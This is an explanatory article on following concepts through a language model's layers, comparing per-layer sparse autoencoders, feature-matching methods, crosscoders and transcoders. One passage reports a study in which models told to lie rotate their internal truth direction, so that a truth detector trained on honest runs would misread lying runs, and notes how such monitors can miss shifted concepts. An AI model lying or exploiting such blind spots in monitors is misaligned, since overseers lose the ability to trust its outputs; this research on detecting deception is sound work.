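# Following a concept through a language model's layers: per-layer dictionaries, crosscoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

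## What does it mean to follow a concept through a model's layers?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Its main subject today is the large language model, a network that receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. Researchers can often find a concept within a single layer, as a pattern of activity that appears when, say, the text is in French or a statement is false. Following that concept into the next layer is harder. The next layer may represent it in the same way, represent it differently, or use it to compute another concept, and the common ways of checking can give different answers about which of these happened.

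A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and that a person can often read as a concept. There are two broad approaches to following features through a model's layers. One learns a separate dictionary of features for each layer and connects the dictionaries afterwards. The other learns features that span several layers from the start. To judge between them, we need some idea of what passes from layer to layer and what it would mean for a feature at layer 10 and a feature at layer 11 to be the same.

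### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps one long vector, 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

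The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Under this formula, the stream at any layer equals the original token embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP block so far.

Attention blocks move information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks handle each position separately, and much of the computation of new features happens in them. An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, called neurons. It passes each neuron through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream.

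Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer adds its negative. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found hints that some neurons clear the stream in this way, since their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Space in the stream is short because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one.

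The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 300th number in the vector therefore has no particular meaning, and if a concept has a simple representation in the stream, that representation is a direction.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons inside an MLP do have preferred axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so they were the natural first place to look for concepts. But in language models, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right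 angles. Features stored this way interfere, since each active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. The interference does little harm when features are rare, because two neighbours are seldom active together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, then measuring the vector along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero and recovers the right answer exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method could distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

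Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Neurons that respond to several things do not prove it, because this can happen even when there are only as many features as neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each feature will activate both neurons. The hypothesis does, however, give a reason to look for many more directions than there are dimensions.

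A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for that search. It is a small network that takes the activation vector $h$ from one place in the model, turns it into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and rebuilds $h$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

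The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, pushes most of them to zero. This sum is a substitute for L0, the number of features active on a token (papers usually report the average over many tokens), which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Penalizing the sum also favors activations that are smaller than they should be. Later designs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest activations or by learning a threshold for each feature.

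The SAEs in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have 32,000 features for GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 16,000 for a Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions. In the Gemma SAEs, the average L0 (the number of features active on a token) ranges from 59 to 141 depending on the layer, so fewer than 1% of features are active on a typical token.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Many papers identify a feature with its decoder direction alone, while *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats the pair as the feature, a difference that matters when comparing layers.

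### Three tests for calling two features the same

An SAE at layer 10 and an SAE at layer 11 are trained separately, so feature 4,012 in one doesn't correspond to feature 4,012 in the other just because they share a number. Matching features across layers requires a test, and three are in use.

The **same direction** criterion compares two features' decoder directions, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Computing it requires only the dictionaries' weights, not text. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) uses this cosine to track where features originate, how they propagate and where they disappear.

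Two features from different layers can be treated as the same if they are **active on the same inputs**. This can be tested by running both dictionaries over a body of text and checking whether the two features activate on the same tokens, and about as strongly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) build this criterion into their method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and contrast it with earlier work that fitted one set of directions to all layers. With their method, a feature can change direction from layer to layer and still count as one feature.

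Two features can also be treated as the same concept if they have **the same effect on what follows**. To test this, researchers change each feature by a fixed amount and compare the results. A version that takes little compute uses the dot product between the direction a feature writes and the direction a later component reads, an instance of what Elhage and colleagues called virtual weights. A more thorough version reruns the rest of the model. This criterion is the least tidy of the three because one feature can have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore repeats the same intervention across contexts and measures how consistent the results are.

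A stream with two dimensions is enough to set the tests against each other. Suppose a feature for French text lies along (1, 0) after layer 1 and along (0.6, 0.8) after layer 2. Layer 2 can bring this about by adding (−0.4, 0.8) for every unit of the feature's strength. On four tokens:

| Token | Strength of "French" | Stream after layer 1 | Stream after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
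| B | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| D | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Someone who requires a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match would conclude that the French feature disappeared at layer 2 and a new one appeared there.

Comparing the two features across the inputs gives the opposite result. Token A measures 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2 along the new direction, and token C measures 1. These values equal the old strengths, so the correlation between the two features is 1.

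The effect of a direction depends on which later neuron reads it. A neuron that reads along (0, 1) receives 0 from a unit of the old direction and 0.8 from a unit of the new one, while a neuron that reads along (1, 0.5) receives 1 from either. These are only the direct effects. If someone adds a unit of (1, 0) after layer 1 and then runs layer 2, layer 2 rotates it like any other French signal, and the first neuron receives 0.8. A claim that two features have the same effect therefore needs to specify whether the layers in between were recomputed after the change or held fixed.

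The direction test can also make the opposite error and match features that represent different concepts. Suppose layer 2 reuses the vacated direction (1, 0) for legal text, which occurs on tokens B and D. The legal-text feature's decoder direction then has a cosine of 1 with the old French feature, though the two concepts share no tokens. An encoder that reads along (1, −0.75) separates them, returning 1 for a unit of legal text and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for a unit of French. A decoder direction alone is therefore weak evidence of what activates a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point about toy models whose true features are known, where a decoder direction can be correct even though the encoder never activates it when the feature is present.

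### How far real concepts turn

In real models, the direction that represents a concept normally turns from layer to layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's vector in one layer and its counterpart in the next. These small turns can add up to a large one. If every layer turned the vector in a new direction, a cosine of 0.89 per layer would leave about 0.31 after ten layers, and the measured similarity does decay over 10 or 11 layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) finds an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the band of layers in which the concept becomes clearly separable.

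Much of this turning has little to do with any particular concept. In the concept-vector measurements, pseudo-concepts drift by the same amount as real ones, and the pattern of similarities among all the concepts barely changes from layer to layer. A single linear map, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicts the directions of the remaining quarter four layers later with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 if we assume the directions don't change. These scores may overstate the map's accuracy, because the vectors at every layer come from the same texts and share sampling noise. But *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the same pattern for steering directions (vectors that researchers add to the stream to change behaviour), which rotate together across layers and keep their relations to one another.

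A low cosine similarity between a concept's directions at two layers is weak evidence that the model changed that concept in particular, because all the directions may have moved together.

### Four fates of a concept

Four things can happen to a concept between one layer and the next. The table shows each one using the toy example, starting from one unit of French along (1, 0).

| What happens | What the layer adds | Same direction? | Same inputs? | Same effect? |
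|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried unchanged | nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Strengthened | (0.5, 0) | yes | yes, 1.5 times as strong | same kind, 1.5 times as large |
| Re-expressed in a new direction | (−0.4, 0.8) | no, cosine 0.6 | yes | depends on the reader |
| Used to compute another concept | a new vector, under some condition | usually no | in part | usually no |

A model needs no computation to carry a feature from one layer to the next, because the residual stream keeps whatever is in it. But this persistence complicates per-layer dictionaries, which list the feature again at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features persist through five layers and combine into a third, which is present in the last three. Ideal per-layer SAEs would list 13 features for these three concepts, and most of the causal arrows would only connect a feature to its own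 copy in another layer.

When a feature's contribution grows over several layers, the layers may be building it jointly, or one layer may have produced it by itself and the next amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues saw such growth in many features and could not tell from the pattern of growth alone which had happened.

The French example is a case of re-expression, which Lindsey and colleagues suspect is common. Features present both before an MLP and in its output tend to point in only loosely similar directions in the two places, which suggests that MLPs pass many features along with the same content but in a different direction.

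Computing a new concept from existing ones requires the nonlinearity. If French has strength $a$ and legal text has strength $b$, each either 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is active only when both are present. It can write "French legal text" along a separate direction while leaving the original two concepts in place. Lindsey and colleagues found a looser example in a real model, where the strongest inputs to a feature for words that mark uniqueness were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional".

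The last two cases are the hardest to tell apart, and the same-inputs test can fail to separate them. Suppose a model computes "in France" from "Paris". If Paris is the only French place in the text, the two features are active on the same tokens, and a method that groups features by their inputs will treat them as one concept that changed direction. Only an intervention, or text that mentions another French place such as Lyon, would show the difference.

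The distinction matters to a safety auditor because a monitor can fail in either case. A detector that looks for a concept along its direction in an earlier layer can miss it, or give the wrong answer, in a later layer where that direction has changed. A detector for one concept may also miss a second concept that the model computes from it.

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ambiguity arises in practice. The researchers gave language models true and false statements, with instructions either to answer honestly or to lie, and at each layer they found the direction that separates the true statements from the false. In the early layers where that direction first becomes clear, it is about the same under both instructions. In the middle layers, the lying direction rotates until it is nearly opposite to the honest one. The general drift of the stream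 cannot explain this difference, because the comparison is between two prompts at the same layer. A truth detector built on late layers of honest runs would therefore tend to label true statements false, and false statements true, in a lying run.

The cosines fit two accounts. The model may have reversed the direction it uses to represent truth, or it may have computed a second concept, the answer it is about to give, which is the opposite of the truth whenever it lies. If the second account is right, the original truth signal might still be in the residual stream, where an auditor could find it. Yang and colleagues also copied the activity of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, which shifted both the answer and the direction. They conclude that the two shifts have a common cause, but they don't claim that the rotation produces the lie.

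The methods under comparison differ in which test of sameness they rely on and in which fates they can tell apart:

- Per-layer SAEs, matched afterwards: one dictionary for each layer, with links drawn later by direction, inputs or effect.
- Crosscoders: one dictionary for many layers, in which each feature has a separate direction at every layer.
- Per-layer transcoders: sparse stand-ins that predict each MLP's output from its input.
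- Cross-layer transcoders: transcoders whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
- Attribution graphs: maps, usually drawn with transcoder features, of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output on a single prompt.

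## Can dictionaries trained one layer at a time be matched afterwards?

Separately trained dictionaries number their features arbitrarily, so following feature 12 from layer 5 to layer 6 requires searching the layer 6 dictionary for a counterpart, which may not exist. Two dictionaries with 16,384 features each have about 268 million possible pairs, so the search needs a score that can be computed automatically for every pair. Some methods score pairs using the dictionaries' weights, and others use the tokens that activate the features.

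### Pairing features by their weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, assume that two layers hold much the same features in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together, and it needs no text to do so. Write $d^A_i$ for the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer A. SAE Match chooses the permutation $P$, a one-to-one pairing of all the features, that minimises the total squared distance:

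$$P^{(A\to B)}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_i\lVert d^A_i-d^B_{P(i)}\rVert^2=\arg\max_{P}\sum_i d^A_i\cdot d^B_{P(i)}$$

The two forms are equivalent because the squared lengths of the vectors add up to the same total under any pairing, so only the dot products depend on the pairing. Finding the best pairing is a linear assignment problem, like assigning $n$ workers to $n$ jobs, one each, and standard algorithms solve it.

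Since no feature may have two partners, the best overall pairing can match a feature with something other than its closest match. Suppose feature $a$ at layer 5 has dot products of 0.9 with $x$ and 0.8 with $y$ at layer 6, while $b$ has 0.85 with $x$ and 0.1 with $y$. Both are closest to $x$. The best pairing matches $a$ with $y$ and $b$ with $x$, for a total of 1.65, because matching $a$ with $x$ and $b$ with $y$ totals only 1.0.

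The main experiments also included the encoder weights in the distance. Decoder weights alone did about as well, but encoder weights alone did poorly.

Differences in scale between layers complicate matching. The activations of Gemma 2, the model in these experiments, grow longer from layer to layer, while decoder directions keep about the same length. The growth appears in the dictionaries' thresholds instead. These dictionaries use JumpReLU, a function that outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$, which training sets separately for each feature. SAE Match folds this threshold into the weights. It divides the feature's encoder weights and bias by $\theta$, multiplies its decoder direction by $\theta$, and sets the threshold to 1. For example, a feature with threshold 2, activation 3 and decoder direction $d$ contributes $3d$ to the reconstruction. After folding, its activation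 is 1.5 and its decoder vector is $2d$, so it still contributes $3d$. The decoder vector's length now reflects the scale of its layer, so the squared distance compares scale as well as direction.

To match features in layers further apart, one can solve the assignment problem for those two layers directly or chain the pairings of neighbouring layers. If feature 12 at layer 5 pairs with feature 907 at layer 6, and 907 pairs with feature 44 at layer 7, the chain pairs 12 with 44.

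Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection with dictionaries for every layer. They followed 100 features along paths of 16 layers. At each step, a language model compared written descriptions of the two matched features and labelled them "same", "maybe" or "different", making about 1,600 judgements. Folding raised the share of favourable labels, but almost no pairs in the first layers were labelled "same", and that share began to rise only after layer 10. From there, a feature's matches stayed recognisably similar for about five layers.

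The researchers attribute the early failures mainly to uneven L0, the number of features active on an average token. L0 is 141 for the layer 2 dictionary, 59 for layer 3 and 125 for layer 4. A one-to-one pairing between layers 2 and 3 can't work well if more than half of the active features at layer 2 have no active partner at layer 3. When the researchers switched to dictionaries with more even L0, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

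This explanation covers only part of the problem. The original dictionaries have similar L0 from layer 5 to layer 24, between 68 and 83, but "same" labels stay rare until layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare. Consistent with this, the chance that two matched features are active together is lower in the early layers but doesn't fall to zero, so some of the pairs that the judge rejected do carry information.

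In another test they skipped a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, renumbered the features by the pairing, and decoded them with the next layer's dictionary. Beyond layer 10, this raised the model's prediction error only a little. But this is limited support for the matches, because decoding with the *old* layer's dictionary, with no matching, did just as well in the later layers and better in the early ones. The test mostly reflects how little one layer changes the residual stream.

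*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, a later paper by an overlapping team, drops the one-to-one requirement. Its method, Feature Flow, matches each feature to the feature in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity, so several features can have the same match. Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2, this simpler rule predicted the next layer's activations better than any of the permutations. Contrary to the earlier result, folding barely changed the permutation the solver found, though it helped in carrying activation strengths from one layer to the next.

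Feature Flow usually traces a feature backward through the layers. It compares a feature in the residual stream after a layer with features in the stream before that layer and in the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP blocks. The three scores suggest where the feature arose. Repeating this step layer by layer produces a flow graph of the earlier features from which it appears to come.

### Pairing features by the tokens they respond to

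Comparing features across layers by cosine similarity assumes that a direction means the same thing in both layers. This becomes less true as the layers get further apart, because a feature's direction changes from layer to layer. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is on each, instead of by its decoder direction. To compare a feature at layer 5 with one at layer 11, they look up the model's activations for both sets of tokens in the same layer. This needs no map between layers, because every token position has activations in every layer.

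The distance between the two features is their optimal transport distance, which is the least movement of weight needed to turn one weighted set into the other. Each move counts as the amount of weight times the distance between the two activation vectors. Suppose one feature has half its weight on token 1 and half on token 2, and another has half on token 2 and half on token 3. The half on token 2 stays in place and the other half moves from token 1 to token 3, so the distance is half the gap between those two tokens' activations. If tokens 1 and 3 are "Monday" and "Tuesday" in similar sentences, the gap is probably small, and the features count as close although they share only one token.

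Cao and colleagues compared this method with SAE Match and Feature Flow on GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In each setting, they sampled 100 feature pairs and had a language model caption each feature from the tokens that activate it. A judge then decided whether the two captions in each pair were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar. "Chained" means that the method matched neighbouring layers one after another.

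| Layers matched | Optimal transport | Feature Flow, direct | SAE Match, direct | Feature Flow, chained | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – | – |
| Gemma 2, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
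| Gemma 2, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Optimal transport scores highest in every comparison. Its lead is large on Gemma 2, but on GPT-2 it is small for a sample of 100 pairs. The paper's error margins, mostly one to three points, cover only the judge's inconsistency over five rounds. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream, where features persist by default, while the Gemma SAEs were trained on the outputs of MLP blocks, each of which writes something new. Much of the success of weight-based matching on neighbouring layers may come from persistence in the residual stream, but this comparison can't settle that because the models and the types of SAE also differ.

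The scoring also favours optimal transport, because that method matches features by their most active tokens and the judge read captions written from activating tokens. In a second check that didn't depend on captions, Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches and measured how well the result reconstructed the layer. For layers 12 and 25 of Gemma 2, the reconstruction captured 91.15% of the variance with optimal transport and 91.14% with either of the older methods matched directly. The methods are practically tied on this measure, so the large gap in the table is stronger evidence about what activates the features than about what they do.

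A smaller experiment tested finer distinctions. On sums such as "3+5=", some features of Gemma 2 are active only when the first number is 5, for example. Volunteers who saw the activation patterns, without knowing which method had produced each match, ranked the optimal-transport matches well above the others. The experiment shows that the method can tell similar features apart, but all the features came from layer 19, so it doesn't test whether the method can do so across layers.

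### How errors build up along a chain

The GPT-2 results show what chaining costs. Between layers 5 and 6, the judge accepted 66.2% of Feature Flow's matches. Reaching layer 11 takes six such steps. If every step were as accurate as the first and a single bad match spoiled the chain, the share of good chains would be

$$0.662^6\approx 0.084,$$

or 8.4%. The measured figure is 7.8%. For SAE Match the same sum gives 3.0%, against a measured 6.8%, so some of its chains apparently go wrong and still end at a similar feature. Matching layers 5 and 11 directly gave 20.0% and 22.2%. A chain does worse because a wrong step hands it a different feature, and every later step then follows that feature, however accurate the later steps are.

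Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma 2, the chained results are about as good as the direct ones, but the direct results are so poor that chaining could hardly do worse.

A published flow graph traces such a chain backward from a feature at layer 24 of Gemma 2 whose description mentions particle physics and the Standard Model. The descriptions stay with particle physics down to layer 7, then change to dark matter detection at layer 6, mathematical notation at layer 5, and particle physics again at layer 4. By layer 2 the description is about numerical data from surveys, and at layer 0 it is about neglect or care in family relationships. The family feature is probably unrelated to the layer 24 feature. It appears in the chain because a search for the highest cosine always returns a feature, even when nothing in the dictionary is close.

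A cutoff would stop the chain earlier, but it is hard to set. In one of its steering experiments, Feature Flow ended a graph wherever the cosine between neighbouring layers fell below 0.5. That rule would cut this chain between layers 17 and 16, where the cosine is 0.48, even though the descriptions at both layers concern particle physics.

### Two dictionaries for the same layer

All of these methods treat a missing match as information about the model, but it may instead be an accident of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same partner,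 each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many, but not all, of these were hard to interpret. One interpretable feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words.

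If two runs on the same layer share 42% of their features, then separately seeded dictionaries for layers 10 and 11 might share only about 42% even if layer 11 changed nothing. A match rate between layers is therefore evidence of change only to the extent that it falls below the same-layer rate.

Shared seeds can cause the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this shared seed. Balagansky and colleagues got large errors when they paired features by index, so the seed didn't keep matching features in the same positions. But it could still have pushed neighbouring dictionaries towards the same choice of features wherever the data allowed several.

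How well features match across seeds depends on how the dictionaries are trained. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features match in dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% in those of 4,096 and 54.5% in those of 32,768, though the largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active features per token. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can look finished while decoder directions from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

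The most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. It trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, judging by decoder direction alone. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. With more training, the share of these unstable features fell, but it levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

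The unstable features tend to respond to rare surface patterns, such as words beginning with "Tro", and they have less effect on the model's predictions. Deleting many of them raised its prediction error only slightly, while deleting far fewer stable features raised it much more. Matches with the next layer also occur mostly among stable features, so an important concept is more likely to have a match than the overall rate suggests. An auditor can improve the odds further by training several dictionaries per layer and following only the features that recur, but this may exclude a rare feature the auditor is looking for.

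The unstable features point in different directions from run to run, but together they fill much the same lower-dimensional part of the space, so they are not noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where they placed 80 true features in general directions and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well. A group of features may therefore have a clear counterpart at the next layer even when none of its members does.

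### Partial matches

A feature can also lack a single counterpart because the other dictionary divides the concept differently. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for French text and another has four, for French text about law, cooking, sport and everything else. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) calculates how similar each part would measure to the original. It weights features by energy, the average of the squared activation. If one part accounts for a share $s$ of the original feature's energy, the similarity between their activations is $\sqrt{s}$. Four equal parts would each score $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$. A cutoff of 0.7 would reject all four, and French text would seem to be missing from the second dictionary even though its four features together represent all of it.

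One-to-one pairing also works badly in this case, because it matches only one of the four correctly and forces the other three to pair with unrelated features. Feature Flow's backward search works better because it can match all four to the same earlier feature.

Suvorikova and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no matches with fractions. They also use optimal transport, but across whole dictionaries. Their method finds the optimal way to distribute all of each feature's energy among the features of the other dictionary. In two SAEs for a very small model trained on children's stories, one feature from each responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's energy went to its counterpart, but this made up only 54.76% of the counterpart's energy. The first feature is nearly contained in the second, which also covers a good deal else, and a single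 similarity score would hide this difference.

The fractions depend on the text. In the same small model, the overall mismatch between the same dictionaries was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. These comparisons were between dictionaries trained with different seeds at one layer. Comparisons between layers have the same ambiguity, and the model itself may also have divided the concept.

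### Do matched features have the same effect?

Matching features by direction or tokens doesn't show whether the model uses them in the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues study a simplified case in which everything after the dictionary's layer acts linearly. They prove that the similarity of two features' effects is then the similarity of their activations multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. Two features with identical directions therefore have an effect similarity of zero if they are never active together.

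To test effects across layers, Feature Flow took active features at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2, subtracted the contribution of each feature's matched ancestor, and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched the feature off far more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so the cosine ranking contains causal information. However, the test left out every feature whose matched ancestors were all inactive, which was the most common situation in a companion experiment. The success rates therefore apply only to features with at least one active matched ancestor.

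They also used flow graphs to steer what the model writes. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten physics-related features, added related features from the flow graphs, and had the model continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. A language model graded the continuations for topic and coherence. Weakening the matched features in all layers up to a chosen one suppressed the topic better than editing a single layer or only the original ten features, and the result depended less on the strength of the edit. When promoting a topic, such as weddings or religion, editing many layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent.

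The gain shows that flow graphs are useful for steering, but it is weaker evidence that their links are correct, because editing many layers changes more features than editing one, and the researchers chose which matches to keep partly by reading their descriptions. Earlier work had found that strengthening a layer-12 feature for London produced text about fashion and exhibitions. The feature's flow graph runs back through fashion-related features in the early layers. This could explain the side effect, though the explanation came after the effect was already known.

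The strictest test so far of whether matched features have similar effects used two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP, rather than language models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched features between SAEs trained from different seeds at the same layer. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared how the network's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to chance.

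All the pairs that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions, but such cosines were not enough. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this standard failed. A formula from the same paper helps to explain why. At the layer where the features sit, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the original contribution, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

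where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the activations agree across the image, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the activations agree perfectly, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least $1-0.7^2=0.51$, about twice the 0.25 that Li's standard allows. The cutoff of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues use to call two features the same is therefore too loose for anyone who wants to swap one for the other.

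Checking this formula takes much less compute than rerunning the network, and the formula correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs. But it can't be applied directly across two different layers, because a feature that changed direction but kept the same function would fail the check.

Other methods link the layers during training. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) starts at the output and works backward, training each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. Crosscoders learn one dictionary across layers, so there are no separate dictionaries to match.

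## What changes when one dictionary is trained on all layers at once?

A crosscoder has one list of features for many layers and gives each feature a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in 2024 to address two problems with per-layer dictionaries. If several layers build a feature together, each layer's dictionary contains only part of it, and if a feature stays in the residual stream for many layers, the dictionary for each of those layers lists it again.

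### Shared work and duplicates

Superposition lets a model spread a feature over many neurons in one layer. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, a model can also spread a feature over neurons in several layers. Suppose layers 5 and 6 both detect French legal text from features that were already in the stream after layer 4. Layer 5 adds 0.6 units of the French legal text feature and layer 6 adds 0.4, but layer 6 does not use what layer 5 wrote. The two layers then work in parallel, like halves of one wide layer.

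In cross-layer superposition, several layers jointly produce one feature. Lindsey and colleagues argue that this is natural in a model with more layers than its computation has steps, since several layers can then share a step. If layers 5 and 6 each produce part of a feature, a dictionary trained only on layer 5's output would contain a weak version of it, with no sign that layer 6 supplies the rest.

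In a hypothetical example, ideal per-layer SAEs have 13 features for only three concepts, because they duplicate each concept across layers. In a graph of these features, ten arrows would connect a feature to its own copy at the next layer, and only four would show how the first two concepts produce the third. An ideal crosscoder would need only three features and two arrows, one from each of the first two concepts to the third.

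Fewer copies of a feature also make explanations shorter. If a feature at layer 10 depends on one that arose at layer 1, an analyst using per-layer SAEs must trace the dependence through a copy at each layer in between, while a suitable crosscoder connects the two directly. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this direct connection probably differs from the model's actual causal mechanism.

### One set of directions for every layer

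Dictionaries trained on many layers at once predate crosscoders. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) pooled the activations from all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model, and fitted one set of directions to them. To see which layers a feature matters in, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer. These averages rise and fall smoothly across the layers.

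One of their features comes to detect "left" as a verb, as in "he left his family". At layer 0 it responds to the word in all its senses, including the one in "left hand". By layer 2 most of its strongest examples are verbs, and by layer 4 all of them are. At layer 4, a classifier using only this feature to recognise the verb reached an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 100.)

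In this example, the direction stays the same while the inputs that activate it change, so it counts as one feature by the same-direction test but not by the same-inputs test. Another feature found by Yun and colleagues responds to brackets and numbers at layers 4 and 6, and to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", from layer 8. They read this as a pattern that develops gradually. It could also be two concepts represented by the same direction at different depths, and a dictionary with fixed directions can't distinguish these cases.

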